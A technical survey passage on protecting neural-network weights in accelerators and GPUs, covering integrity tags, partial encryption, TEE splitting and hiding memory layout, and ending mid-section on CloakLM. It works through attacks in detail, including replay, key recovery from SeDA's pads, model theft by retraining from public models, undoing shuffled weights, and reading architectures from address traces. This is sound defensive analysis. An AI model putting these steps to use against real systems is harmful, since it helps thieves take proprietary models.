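Its version numbers follow one pattern, which three numbers describe completely:

(1^η, 2^η, …, κ^η)^ρ

Here η is the number of tiles that share a version, κ is the number of updates, and ρ is the number of times the whole sequence repeats. If there are two input channels, three output channels and room on the die for one output tile, the chip writes three partial results after the first input channel and completes them after the second. The version sequence is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and it repeats for each part of the image. Convolution, matrix multiplication and pooling all fit the pattern.

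For integrity, the chip computes a 32-byte tag whenever it reads or writes a 64-byte block. The tag is a hash of the block's contents, a secret number, the layer, the feature map (one channel of a layer's data), the version number and the block's position. The chip does not store this tag. It XORs it into one of three registers:

- MAC_W collects the tags of all blocks that a layer writes.
- MAC_R collects the tags of partial results that the same layer reads back.
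- MAC_FR collects the tags of the finished output when the next layer reads it for the first time.

Every version of a block that the layer writes must come back exactly once, either as a partial result or as finished output. The chip therefore checks that

MAC_W = MAC_FR ⊕ MAC_R

If a layer writes one block three times, with tags t1, t2 and t3, then MAC_W is t1 ⊕ t2 ⊕ t3. The layer reads back the first two versions, so MAC_R is t1 ⊕ t2, and the next layer contributes t3. If an attacker replays version 1 when the chip expects version 2, the chip hashes the old contents with the new version number. The resulting tag matches neither t1 nor t2, so MAC_W no longer equals MAC_R ⊕ t3.

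Checking a whole layer with one tag works only if the next layer reads every block. If dynamic pruning skips a block, its tag is missing from MAC_FR and the check raises a false alarm, although computed version numbers tolerate such pruning. Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude networks whose memory accesses depend on the data. Lookup tables pose a similar problem, because the chip would have to read an entire table to check the few entries it needs against a layer tag. Hua and colleagues kept a tag for each 64-byte block of the tables in DLRM.

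The check for data that the chip reads several times also has a gap. A further register combines the tags of all reads of the same input, and two equal tags in it cancel to zero. Shrivastava and Sarangi expect the register to hold zero after an even number of reads, and they consider the data safe because the main equation has already verified the first read. But if the chip reads a block four times and an attacker changes it in DRAM after the second read, the register holds t ⊕ t ⊕ t′ ⊕ t′, where t and t′ are the block's tags before and after the change. This is also zero, so the chip computes twice with altered data and neither check fails. The paper proposes the same kind of register for weights.

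### Combining tags without allowing swaps

XOR gives the same result in any order, so if each tag depended only on the contents of its block, an attacker could swap two blocks of a layer without changing the combined tag, and the network would multiply the wrong numbers. Xuan and colleagues call this a re-permutation attack. SeDA prevents it by hashing each block together with its address, version number, layer, feature map and position, so that a block in the wrong place produces a different tag. The attack would also fail against Securator, whose tags already contained the layer, map, version and position, although Xuan and colleagues raise it while discussing Securator's shortcomings.

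As with single tags, the version number prevents replay even if the chip keeps the layer tag in DRAM and an attacker restores old copies of both the tag and the layer's whole output.

Combined tags can also cause false alarms, as Xuan and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper. If layer 1 hashes its strips and layer 2 hashes its squares, the two layers compute different tags for the same unaltered data, and the totals disagree. The layers have to hash the same blocks, which is the main reason SeDA and its successor look for a block that fits both tilings. SeDA takes its block size from SecureLoop's search, and the successor uses the formula above.

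SeDA arranges the tags in levels. Block tags let the chip check small pieces in any order. XORing all the block tags in a layer gives the layer tag, and there are few enough layer tags to fit on the compute die. A single model tag can cover all the weights. The 2026 paper adds a level between block and layer, with a tag for each tile.

### Alarms that come late

The more data a tag covers, the later the chip detects an error. With a tag for every 64 bytes, the chip can reject a bad block before using it. Securator detects an error in one layer's output only after the next layer has read all of that output and computed with it. With SeDA's model tag, the chip detects the error at the end of the inference.

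Coarser tags also locate corrupted data less precisely. If a block tag fails, the device could reload just those 64 bytes from storage, but if a model tag fails, it has to reload all 14 GB. This matters little in Securator, which reboots after any failed check, but finer tags would help a device that has to recover quickly from an ordinary memory fault.

The effect of the delay depends on whether the chip starts computing before the check finishes. *SILK* (2026), a proposal for language models whose weights take only a few bits each, describes two options for large blocks. The chip can wait until it has checked the whole block, which stalls the computation. Or it can start computing at once and check the block later, but then its designers must ensure that unchecked data has no irreversible effect. That makes the circuit harder to verify and may open a side channel.

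SILK puts small checks inside the weight data. Each unit of weights contains some bits that must satisfy a keyed equation, and a unit that passes also confirms the one before it. The chip may compute with confirmed weights, but it keeps the results on the die until the tag for the whole segment matches.

Holding back the result would also make Securator's and SeDA's late checks safer. An image classifier can withhold its answer until the last check with little harm, because the wait is at most one inference. A driving system could discard a frame that fails the check and use the next one, if it can tolerate missing a frame and the attacker cannot spoil every frame. The side channel is a smaller concern on an accelerator with a fixed schedule, because altered data changes neither the addresses nor the timing.

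### Several pads from one AES engine

Encryption needs its own hardware, whatever the size of the tagged blocks. One AES run produces a 16-byte pad, so Securator uses four engines side by side for each 64-byte block. The 2026 paper compares three types of engine. A pipelined engine delivers a pad every cycle and uses 78,800 logic gates. A parallel engine takes 11 cycles per pad and uses 9,200 gates, while a serial engine takes 336 cycles and uses 3,000 gates.

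AES engines take up little of a large chip. Hua and colleagues estimated that they would add only 0.3% to the area of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit. Lee and colleagues object that earlier designs considered only large, power-hungry accelerators like this one, and that their choices do not suit low-power ones. For Eyeriss, a low-power research chip, they calculated that three fast engines, one each for weights, inputs and outputs, would take 416,700 gates together with the circuits for the tags. That is about 35% as many gates as the chip's existing logic uses.

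SeDA's "bandwidth-aware" encryption gets several pads from a single AES run. AES works in rounds and derives a separate key for each round from the main key. SeDA computes one pad S for the block in the usual way, from the address and version number, then XORs it with a different round key for each 16 bytes, giving S ⊕ K1, S ⊕ K2, and so on. In the simulations, area and power hardly grew with bandwidth because XOR gates are tiny, while both rose steadily for designs that add AES engines.

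Xuan and colleagues argue in 2026 that this is secure because XORing a random-looking pad with an unknown constant gives another random-looking pad. That is true of each pad alone, but not of two pads from the same block. XORing those cancels the shared part:

(S ⊕ K1) ⊕ (S ⊕ K2) = K1 ⊕ K2

The result contains neither the address nor the version number, so it is the same for every block in memory. An attacker who can guess 32 bytes of one block, perhaps because they are all zeros, learns K1 ⊕ K2. The attacker can then compute the XOR of the corresponding two pieces of every other block, the kind of leak that counters are meant to prevent.

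The 2025 version has a worse problem because it uses the round keys in order. AES derives each round key from the previous one by a public rule. In AES with a 128-bit key, the XOR of two successive round keys contains three quarters of the later key, and the last quarter follows from reversing a table lookup. The rule is reversible, so one round key is enough to recover the main key. The attacker would then be able to decrypt everything using the same 32 guessed bytes. The 2026 version makes this shortcut less direct by using randomly chosen combinations of round keys. But unless the chip changes the combination for every block, the difference between two pads still repeats. A designer could avoid the whole problem by keeping SeDA's tags and using ordinary AES engines.

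### What the simulations measured

The results are hard to compare directly because each paper uses a different baseline.

| Design | Workloads | Compared with | Time | Memory traffic | Added area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureLoop* | Several networks | Ordinary scheduler on the same protected chip | up to 33.2% faster | – | 35% of Eyeriss's logic |
| *Securator* | Five image classifiers, an image generator, a transformer | TNPU | 20.56% faster | TNPU's accesses rose by about 21% | 4,210 µm² at 8 nm |
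| SeDA | 13 networks | Unprotected chip | less than 1% slower | +0.12% (server), +0.03% (phone) | Nearly constant as bandwidth grows |

SecureLoop's best-case speedup of 33.2% comes from better planning on a chip that already has encryption, so it does not measure how much adding protection would slow an unprotected chip. The same plans improved the product of energy and running time by up to 50.2%. Both figures come from a simulator, according to the MIT EECS news article *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security*.

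Securator is faster than TNPU because it doesn't store tags. TNPU caches its tags on the die, but about 35% of lookups missed. A 64-byte cache line holds only eight tags, which cover 128 of the values the network streams through. In these simulations, TNPU was 27% slower than an unprotected chip. A gain of 20.56% over TNPU would leave Securator between 5% and 12% slower than the unprotected chip, depending on whether the percentages refer to running time or to speed.

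The baseline figures also changed between the 2022 preprint and the published version. The preprint reported a 16% gain over TNPU. It gave GuardNN's slowdown as 44%, while the published version gives 75% in one place and 64% in another, with the same assumptions about GuardNN's tags.

SeDA's main reported result is an improvement of about 12% on both chips over MgX with 64-byte tags, but Hua and colleagues mostly used 512-byte blocks for MgX. Against that version, the reported slowdowns imply a gain of about 4.5% on the server chip and 3% on the phone chip. Xuan and colleagues did not compare SeDA with Securator, the existing design closest to it.

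The 2026 paper repeats SeDA's figures for speed and traffic and adds figures for the energy used by memory accesses. Compared with unprotected chips, MgX with 64-byte tags used 13.8% more energy on the server chip and 12.9% more on the phone chip, while the new design used less than 1.6% more on either. The paper claims an 87% improvement in energy efficiency, which matches the fall in this extra energy from 12.9% to 1.6%, but total memory energy falls by only about 10%.

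None of these papers reports a manufactured chip. Shrivastava and Sarangi came closest by adding Securator's circuits to the CHaiDNN accelerator on a Xilinx FPGA. They wanted to see what would have to change in the compiler and the host, and found that the three numbers for each layer could be sent with the model as a dummy first layer, without changing the host's code. The prototype cannot raise an alarm when a check fails.

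## Encrypting only part of the weights

The designs described so far reduce the extra traffic for version numbers and tags, but every byte of the model must still pass through an AES engine. Selective encryption reduces that work by encrypting a chosen fraction of the weights and leaving the rest readable in DRAM. The case for it depends on two claims, that encryption engines are too slow for a fast accelerator's memory and that some weights matter so much more than others that a thief gains little without them.

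*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) supports the speed claim with figures for GPUs. The AES engines surveyed in the paper process between 1.5 and 19 GB per second, with 8 GB per second taken as typical. At that rate, a GPU with one engine in each of its six memory controllers can decrypt 48 GB per second, while GDDR memory delivers at least 160 GB per second. In the paper's simulations, encrypting everything reduced the instructions per cycle of matrix multiplication by 45 to 54%.

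A designer could add more encryption engines. Zuo and colleagues reject this because an engine takes up more than 1 mm² and memory controllers get less than 10% of the die. Hua and colleagues' estimate for Google's first Tensor Processing Unit is more favourable. Scaled up to 177 GB per second, the memory bandwidth of the GPU in the SEAL simulations, their estimate implies that the engines would take about 1.6% of the Google chip's area and 9% of its power. The bottleneck therefore depends partly on how much area and power the designer gives to encryption. Selective encryption makes most sense on small chips that have little area or power to spare.

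### How SEAL chooses what to encrypt

SEAL, the design that Zuo and colleagues propose, ranks weights by size. A convolution layer turns several input channels into several output channels. Its weights form a table of small kernels, with one row for each input channel and one column for each output channel. SEAL adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row, a sum known as the ℓ1 norm, and encrypts the rows with the largest sums. For a layer with four input channels, two output channels and a single weight per kernel, encrypting half the rows would look like this:

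| Input channel | Weights in its row | Sum of absolute values | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.8 | 1.7 | Encrypted |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.05 | 0.15 | Readable |
| 3 | −0.6, 0.7 | 1.3 | Encrypted |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | Readable |

The ranking comes from research on pruning, which found that a network can regain its accuracy with some retraining after its rows of small weights are removed. Zuo and colleagues infer that a thief would also learn little from these rows.

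SEAL also encrypts the input channels that the encrypted rows multiply, which are channels 1 and 3 in the example. A layer computes Y = XW, so an attacker who can read both the input X and the output Y can solve for the weights W. With those channels encrypted, an attacker who can read the output can subtract the readable products and learn the sum of the hidden ones, but not their factors. SEAL completely encrypts the first two convolution layers, the last convolution layer and the final fully connected layers, because an attacker may know the network's inputs and outputs.

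Zuo and colleagues show that the hidden factors are safe in layers with two channels, where the attacker can read only one output. An attacker can learn more from larger layers. If a layer had one hidden channel x and two readable outputs with hidden weights a and b, the attacker would learn ax and bx and could divide one by the other to get the ratio of the weights. Several hidden channels mix these ratios, which makes the attack harder, but the two-channel argument does not cover that case.

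SEAL stores each counter beside its data. Each line of memory holds 128 bytes of data on sixteen chips and 8 bytes for the counter on an extra chip, as in server memory with error correction. One access fetches both, so the GPU needs no counter cache. The counter takes 56 bits, and one of the 8 spare bits marks whether the line is encrypted. Programmers choose encryption by allocating memory with a new command, `emalloc()`, instead of the usual `malloc()`. This layout requires non-standard memory, which an accelerator that computes its version numbers would not need. SEAL has no tags either, because its threat model includes eavesdropping but not tampering.

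Zuo and colleagues simulated an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 480 running three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34:

| Encryption | Speed relative to an unprotected GPU | Added inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62–70% | 39–60% |
| SEAL, half of the weights | 93–95% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came from letting data bypass the AES engines. Encrypting only half the weights made the GPU about 20% faster than it was with full counter-mode encryption, and storing counters beside the data added another 7%. The conference version, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021), leaves out the new counter layout and reports a gain of 34% instead of 20% for the same comparison.

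The share of one half came from a simulated theft. The researchers trained the networks on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and gave the attacker another 5,000. The attacker generated 40,000 variants of these and had the device label them. The attacker then copied the readable weights into a new network, set the encrypted weights to random numbers and trained only those.

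| Share of weights encrypted | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% or more | About 75% |
| All | 75% |

The researchers also used the copies to craft adversarial inputs, images with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. When everything was encrypted, about 20% of these images also fooled the original network. SEAL matched this rate when it encrypted at least half of the weights, but the rate rose quickly as the encrypted share fell below 40%.

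### Changing 20 weights per layer

The method in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) leaves far more of the model readable. It is for chips that multiply inside non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, so a thief could read the weights from a device that is switched off. Encrypting and decrypting every weight would take time and wear out the memory, whose cells typically survive between a million and ten billion writes. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest change that would make the model useless.

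They compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, pick the N weights in each layer with the largest gradients, and shift each of them by a small amount ε:

stored weight = true weight + ε × sign(gradient)

This step moves a few weights along the gradient, opposite to the direction training moves them to reduce the error. The key lists the altered positions and the direction of each shift. The chip subtracts the shifts to restore the model. Despite its name, the method hides a few wrong weights among many correct ones rather than making the weights look random.

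On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, altering 20 weights per layer by 0.1 reduced ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.38% to 0.144%, close to random guessing. Cai and colleagues altered up to 30 weights per layer of VGG-16 by 0.2, at most 480 of its 138 million weights, and accuracy fell from 71.59% to 0.818%. Restoring ResNet-101's first layer would take about 4 microseconds in phase-change memory, a type of non-volatile memory.

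The protection depends on the thief not finding the altered weights. These weights stay within the normal range of values when ε is 0.1, but many stand out when it is 0.5. Cai and colleagues recomputed the gradients on the damaged networks, as a thief might. The 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included, on average, 14.3% of the altered weights in ResNet-101 and 40.8% in VGG-16.

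While it computes, the chip restores one layer at a time and then damages it again, so a single copy of the memory never contains the whole correct model. But if a thief copies the memory once while layer 5 is damaged and once while it is restored, the two copies of that layer differ only in the altered weights. A thief who can interrupt the chip at every layer could recover the complete model this way.

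### A useless copy can still be worth stealing

The drop to 0.144% shows that the stolen model fails as it stands. An attacker might still repair the copy with some retraining, or use it to help craft adversarial inputs. A defence can prevent one of these three uses without preventing the others.

A stolen network can fail immediately and still be easy to repair. Suppose a designer shuffles the outputs of a classifier so that no class keeps its place. The stolen copy's accuracy drops to about zero, but everything the network learned is still there, and a thief could undo the shuffle with roughly one labelled picture per class.

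Cai and colleagues do not report trying to retrain the stolen model, but a thief with some labelled images would have a good chance of repairing it this way. More than 99.999% of the stolen weights in their VGG-16 are correct, and ordinary training moves weights in the direction that reduces the error, which is opposite to the shifts.

Cai and colleagues did test adversarial inputs. The damaged VGG-16 classified fewer than 1% of images correctly, yet adversarial images crafted with it reduced the intact network's accuracy from 71.59% to 37.59%. Images crafted with an intact copy reduced it to 11.66%, so the drop caused by the damaged copy was more than half as large. Some of that drop would probably have occurred without any stolen weights, because adversarial images often fool several networks, but they did not test an attacker who had no weights.

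### Retraining from a public model

SEAL was tested against retraining, but two choices weakened the attacker in those tests. First, the attacker froze the stolen weights, which Zuo and colleagues acknowledge can disturb training. Some copies produced less effective adversarial images than copies made without any stolen weights. Second, the attacker filled in the encrypted weights with random numbers. Many deployed networks are fine-tuned versions of public models, so a thief could use the public model's weights instead.

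*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker this advantage. It studies networks split between a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected area of a processor, and an ordinary GPU whose contents the device's owner can read. Running a whole network in a TEE can be 50 times slower, so designers keep only part of it there. The part on the GPU is as exposed as unencrypted weights in DRAM.

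The attacker knows or can infer the network's architecture and starts from a public model with the same or an equivalent one. They overwrite its weights with the stolen ones, then fine-tune the result on labels obtained from the device. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set, which means fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, the stolen copies reached these accuracies:

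| Design | What it protects | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 70.1% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 74.8% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 92.6% | 79.3% |
| ShadowNet | The nonlinear steps, with the other layers disguised | 91.6% | 78.5% |
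| Whole network in the TEE | Everything | 19.9% | 15.4% |

Across three networks and four datasets, copies made with weights stolen from the partly protected models were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as copies made without stolen weights. ShadowNet, which disguises its exposed layers with matrix transformations and shuffled filters, did no better on average than no protection, because the attacker recovered 95% of the disguised weights.

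Magnitude is the closest of these designs to SEAL, since both hide the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues raised its protected share until theft worked no better than against a fully protected network. They had to protect 90.6% of the network's computation on average, and all of it in six of the twelve cases. One of those six was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where Zuo and colleagues had found that protecting half of the weights was enough. The comparison is not exact, because SEAL selects whole rows and also hides the matching activations.

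The two studies also have very different baselines. An attacker with no stolen weights reached 75% accuracy in the SEAL tests and about 20% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The attacker on SEAL had 45,000 labelled images, enough to train a decent copy from scratch, so the readable weights helped little. Stolen weights help far more when the attacker has only a few hundred labels. SEAL therefore matches full encryption against an attacker with many queries and no public model, but probably not against one with few queries and a good model to start from.

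No fixed share works for every network. Protecting the last layers of AlexNet took 39% of the computation on two of the four datasets and 100% on the other two. A designer would have to run the attack on each model and dataset to find the share needed.

### Training the secret part separately

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the owner deciding what to hide only after training the whole network on private data. By then, training has changed every weight, so private information has spread through the entire model.

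Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the private weights from the public ones before training. It keeps a public model unchanged as the backbone, and the owner trains small additional layers, called slices, on the private data. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies. A pruning step then removes slices while accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The slices run in the TEE, while the GPU does most of the backbone's arithmetic. The TEE uses random numbers to mask the activations it sends to the GPU, for the same reason that SEAL encrypts channels.

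TEESlice needs to protect only about 5% of the computation. Stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those made with the whole network hidden. In another test, with up to 30,000 queries, the difference from full protection was not statistically significant. The protection lowered the owner's accuracy by a relative 0.34% on average. On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 2 to 8 for a network entirely inside the TEE and 103 to 495 for an unprotected one.

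An accelerator could use the same division by encrypting the slices and activations and leaving the backbone readable in DRAM. Its designers wouldn't have to decide which private weights matter most, because all of them would be encrypted. But this only works if a public model provides a good enough backbone. A company that trains its own model from scratch has no weights it can safely leave readable.

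### Compression removes the redundancy

SEAL's argument depends on a network having many weights of little importance, which compression removes. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studies networks compressed by tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large table of weights with a chain of smaller tables, called cores, whose product approximates the original. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels has 589,824 weights. If the links between the cores have size 16, the four cores contain 4,096, 65,536, 768 and 48 numbers, together 12% of the original total.

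They applied SEAL's rule to an ordinary and a compressed ResNet-18, using much the same attack as Zuo and colleagues. Encrypting about half the weights again protected the ordinary network as well as full encryption, but the compressed network was less well protected even with more than 90% encrypted. Each number that remains after compression carries more information, so leaving even a few readable reveals more to an attacker.

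TT-SEAL replaces the ranking by size with a ranking by sensitivity, which measures how strongly the network's error and outputs respond to small changes in a core. It then searches for the smallest set of cores whose combined sensitivity exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by running the attack and requiring the stolen copy's accuracy to be at most 3 percentage points above that of a copy made under full encryption. On a prototype chip, the results were:

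| Compressed network | Parameters | Share encrypted | Decryption time, everything encrypted | Decryption time, TT-SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.83 million | 4.89% | 58% of inference | 2.76% of inference |
| MobileNetV2 | 447,000 | 15.92% | 41.8% | 6.15% |
| VGG-16 | 1.51 million | 6.46% | 39% | 2.42% |

TT-SEAL also protected against adversarial images about as well as full encryption did. In one test on ResNet-18, images designed to produce the second most likely label succeeded 98.66% of the time when the attacker had all the convolution weights, 6.61% with TT-SEAL and 6.42% with everything encrypted.

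Other chips would probably save less time than the prototype did. The prototype ran at 100 MHz on an FPGA, and its list of hardware blocks includes no AES engine, which suggests that a processor decrypted the weights in software. With a dedicated engine, encrypting everything would take much less than 58% of the time.

The security result also depends on one particular attack. A thief who copies ResNet-18 under TT-SEAL has 95% of its parameters and needs to learn only about 90,000 more. Min and colleagues' attacker started the missing ones from random numbers, and the paper does not include Zhang and colleagues' attack, which starts from a public model. The threshold comes from the attack that was tested, so a better attack would raise it. The owner could then encrypt more in the next update, but a thief who has already copied the readable weights keeps them.

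### Evidence from language models

SEAL, TT-SEAL and the method of Cai and colleagues were tested only on image classifiers. The evidence on language models comes from research on models split between a TEE and a GPU, where the results depend on how the designer protects the exposed part.

Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on three text classification tasks using BART, a language model that is small by current standards. Stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% when the TEE held the whole model and 81.5% when nothing was protected. For larger models they suggest, but did not test, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. These can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model.

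Other designs give the GPU a disguised version of the private weights, and the TEE then corrects the result. Many of them shuffle the columns of each weight matrix and multiply each column by a secret number. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, lists *Game of Arrows* by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of such disguises in language models. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) explains how an attack called ArrowMatch defeats shuffling and scaling by comparing the disguised columns with those of a public model.

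For example, suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, −1), and fine-tuning changes the first to (3.1, 4). The designer doubles it to (6.2, 8) and moves it to another position. Doubling does not change its direction, so it still points almost the same way as (3, 4) and is more than 60 degrees away from (5, −1). The attacker can therefore tell which column it was, and can get a good estimate of the secret multiplier by comparing its length with that of (3, 4).

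Defenders responded with ArrowCloak, which adds a shared mask vector to the columns to change their directions before shuffling them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then reported a way to break ArrowCloak by exploiting the low-rank structure that arises when many columns change along the same few directions. *Understanding the Security Boundary*, published in September 2026, presents a systematic attack on this whole family of disguises and two new constructions meant to resist it, which other researchers have had little time to test.

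These disguises are weaker than AES because they must preserve much of the original arithmetic, so that the GPU can multiply with the disguised weights and return a result the TEE can correct. An accelerator that decrypts weights on its own die doesn't have this constraint, so the weights it encrypts can look completely random in memory.

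## Hiding where the weights lie

Encrypted weights look random in memory, but their addresses stay readable because the memory chips need them to find the data. Some designers hide the layout, meaning where each part of the model lies and the order in which the chip fetches it. They may do this in addition to encryption, so that the addresses no longer reveal the network's architecture, or instead of encryption, hoping that a thief who copies every weight in the wrong order cannot reassemble the model. Hiding the layout can make an architecture much harder to work out, but it is a weak substitute for encryption because the weights remain readable.

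### What the addresses reveal

In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh showed how to reconstruct a network's architecture from its memory accesses. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, divide the attack into three phases. The attacker sees the address and time of every access, and whether it is a read or a write. Suppose a small image classifier keeps one number at each address and produces this trace:

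| Step | Operation | Addresses | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | 1–36 | 36 |
| 2 | Read | 1001–1018 | 18 |
| 3 | Write | 37–68 | 32 |
| 4 | Read | 37–68 | 32 |
| 5 | Read | 1019–1114 | 96 |
| 6 | Write | 69–71 | 3 |

In the first phase, the attacker finds the layer boundary at addresses 37 to 68, which the chip writes at step 3 and reads back at step 4. The chip reads from the addresses above 1000 but never writes to them, so they hold weights. Layer 1 therefore has 36 inputs, 18 weights and 32 outputs.

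In the second phase, the attacker looks for layer shapes that match these counts. For a convolution layer with square feature maps:

inputs = (input width)² × input channels

outputs = (output width)² × output channels

weights = (kernel width)² × input channels × output channels

The attacker supplies the images, so they know that the input is 6 × 6 with one channel. The 32 outputs could be two 4 × 4 maps, eight 2 × 2 maps or 32 single values. Only the first option fits the layer's 18 weights, because two 3 × 3 kernels on one channel have 3² × 1 × 2 = 18 weights. Layer 2 has 96 weights, or 32 × 3, so it connects all 32 inputs to each of three outputs.

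The attacker cannot always determine details such as padding and pooling from the counts, so several architectures may fit. In the third phase, the attacker trains each candidate and keeps the most accurate one. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on four networks with four to eight layers and found one to eight candidates for each network.

Che and Wang's *DNNCloak* describes two more clues to where one layer ends and the next begins. The first is a change in the rate of memory access, which in their tests averaged 95 accesses per millisecond for convolution layers and only 32 for pooling layers. The second is a jump to a new range of weight addresses.

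Addresses can reveal encrypted weights if the accelerator saves traffic by skipping zeros. Suppose an output is max(0, wx + b), where w is a secret weight, b is a secret bias and the attacker controls x. The attacker can tell when the output becomes zero because the chip stops writing it. If that happens at x = 2, then 2w + b = 0 and w = −b/2. Che and Wang note that in this way an attacker can express all the weights in terms of the bias without decrypting anything.

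### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) gives the strongest guarantee, which is that any two access sequences of the same length look alike to an observer. Path ORAM, a well-known version, arranges encrypted blocks in a binary tree and assigns each block to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a block, the chip fetches every node on its path, assigns the block to a new random path, re-encrypts the nodes and writes them back. A tree with eight leaves has four levels, so reading one block requires four node reads and four node writes. The observer sees a random path each time, even when the chip reads the same block twice, and cannot tell reads from writes.

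The extra traffic grows with the size of the memory. Liu and colleagues put the minimum at about log N accesses for each original one, where N is the number of addresses. A 14 GB model contains about 219 million 64-byte blocks, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 28, so reading all the weights once would move about 390 GB. ORAM also rewrites the weights whenever the chip reads them, so they can't share one fixed version number as they do in MgX.

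ORAM provides more protection than most neural networks need. It is designed for programs whose memory addresses depend on secret data. A network without dynamic pruning or lookup tables accesses the same addresses in the same order for every input, so the addresses reveal its architecture but nothing about the user's data. A designer who only has to hide the architecture can use methods with less overhead.

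### Blurring the layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues use an oblivious shuffle, which rearranges data without revealing the new order. In the simplest version, the chip reads a region of memory onto the die in address order, then writes it back in address order with the contents rearranged and freshly encrypted. The observer sees the same two sweeps whatever the new order is. They chose the Melbourne shuffle, which needs on-die space for only about √N of the N items. Its traffic is a fixed multiple of N, while ORAM needs at least N log N accesses to read N items once.

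To save traffic, the scheme shuffles only 64 to 512 addresses around each layer boundary. It also scatters the whole model's addresses at compile time and adds dummy accesses so that the chip reads and writes every address in a shuffled region once. An observer can still see roughly where a layer ends, but can't identify the exact access. This combination increased the number of candidate architectures by many orders of magnitude. It added 4.5% to memory accesses on average with 64 addresses per shuffle, and 39% with 512.

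Because the region has a fixed size, its overhead does not grow with the network, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also hides proportionally less in a larger network. The first layer of VGG-16 produces 224 × 224 × 64 values, about 3.2 million, and an uncertainty of 512 values is only 0.02% of that. Many shapes might fit the blurred counts, but designers favour round numbers such as 64 channels, so an attacker would try those first.

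DNNCloak creates false layer boundaries by splitting each layer into pieces. After each piece, the chip writes the result to memory and reads it back for the next, as it would between real layers. It keeps a random part of each output in an on-die buffer of up to 32 KB to disguise the output's size. Dummy accesses during pooling make the rate of memory accesses more even.

Che and Wang split AlexNet's layers into 32 pieces on average, which raised the number of possible architectures from 24 to about 13 trillion. All three measures together increased memory time by 26% on average across four image classifiers.

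The design may still reveal when a real layer begins. The pieces of a layer share weights, which the chip keeps on the die to avoid fetching them again, so new weights would arrive only at the start of a real layer. Random addresses do not hide this, because an observer can recognise weights as data that the chip reads but never writes.

### Shuffling in place of encryption

DNNCloak also tries to avoid encrypting most of the weights. For each 3 × 3 kernel, it stores the nine weights in random order and encrypts only a small map of their correct positions. The map adds about 8% to the data. Che and Wang repeated the retraining attack used to test SEAL, and the stolen copies were no more accurate than those made when all the weights were encrypted.

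In the reported results, DNNCloak needed 14% less memory time than an unprotected chip, while full encryption needed 59% more. The saving comes from pruning the smallest 40% of the weights, which an unprotected chip could also do. Without pruning, DNNCloak needed 26% more memory time than the unprotected chip.

The security argument depends on the number of possible orders. Nine weights can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, and a network has thousands of kernels. But a thief with a public version of the model does not have to try them all. Suppose three public weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the private, fine-tuned weights appear in memory as 0.12, 0.49 and −0.21. The thief can sort both lists and match them by rank, which gives the original order of 0.49, −0.21 and 0.12. Che and Wang tested a thief who retrains the network, but not one who sorts the weights.

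### CloakLM

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, June 2026) applies layout hiding to large language models on rented GPUs. It assumes that the model's owner trusts the serving software, operating system and drivers, but not the hardware around them. An attacker could use a neighbouring virtual machine, another GPU on the same network or physical access to obtain raw bytes, but could not obtain the software's record of where each tensor is stored.

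Normally the attacker can do without that record, because serving software such as vLLM places weights in long, contiguous runs and loads the layers in order. CloakLM disrupts this pattern with about 300 lines of code and no hardware changes:

- It fills idle time on the PCIe bus, which connects the host to the GPU, with harmless transfers. This makes useful traffic harder to pick out and slows anyone copying data over the bus.
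- It loads the layers in random order, so that neighbouring addresses no longer mean neighbouring layers.
- It scatters the weights across physical memory in pages of 2 MB, and can move them again while the model is running.

The GPU's programs use virtual addresses, so they run unchanged when the pages are scattered. The GPU translates these addresses into physical ones with page tables, which CloakLM updates when it moves a page.

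#### The attacks it was built to stop

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM with two earlier attacks in mind. In the first, *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reconstructed complete models from PCIe bus traffic. They tested it on three consumer NVIDIA GPUs and three image classifiers, including a VGG and a ResNet. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies had the same accuracy as the originals. The attack required physical access, a commercial bus analyser and an unencrypted bus.

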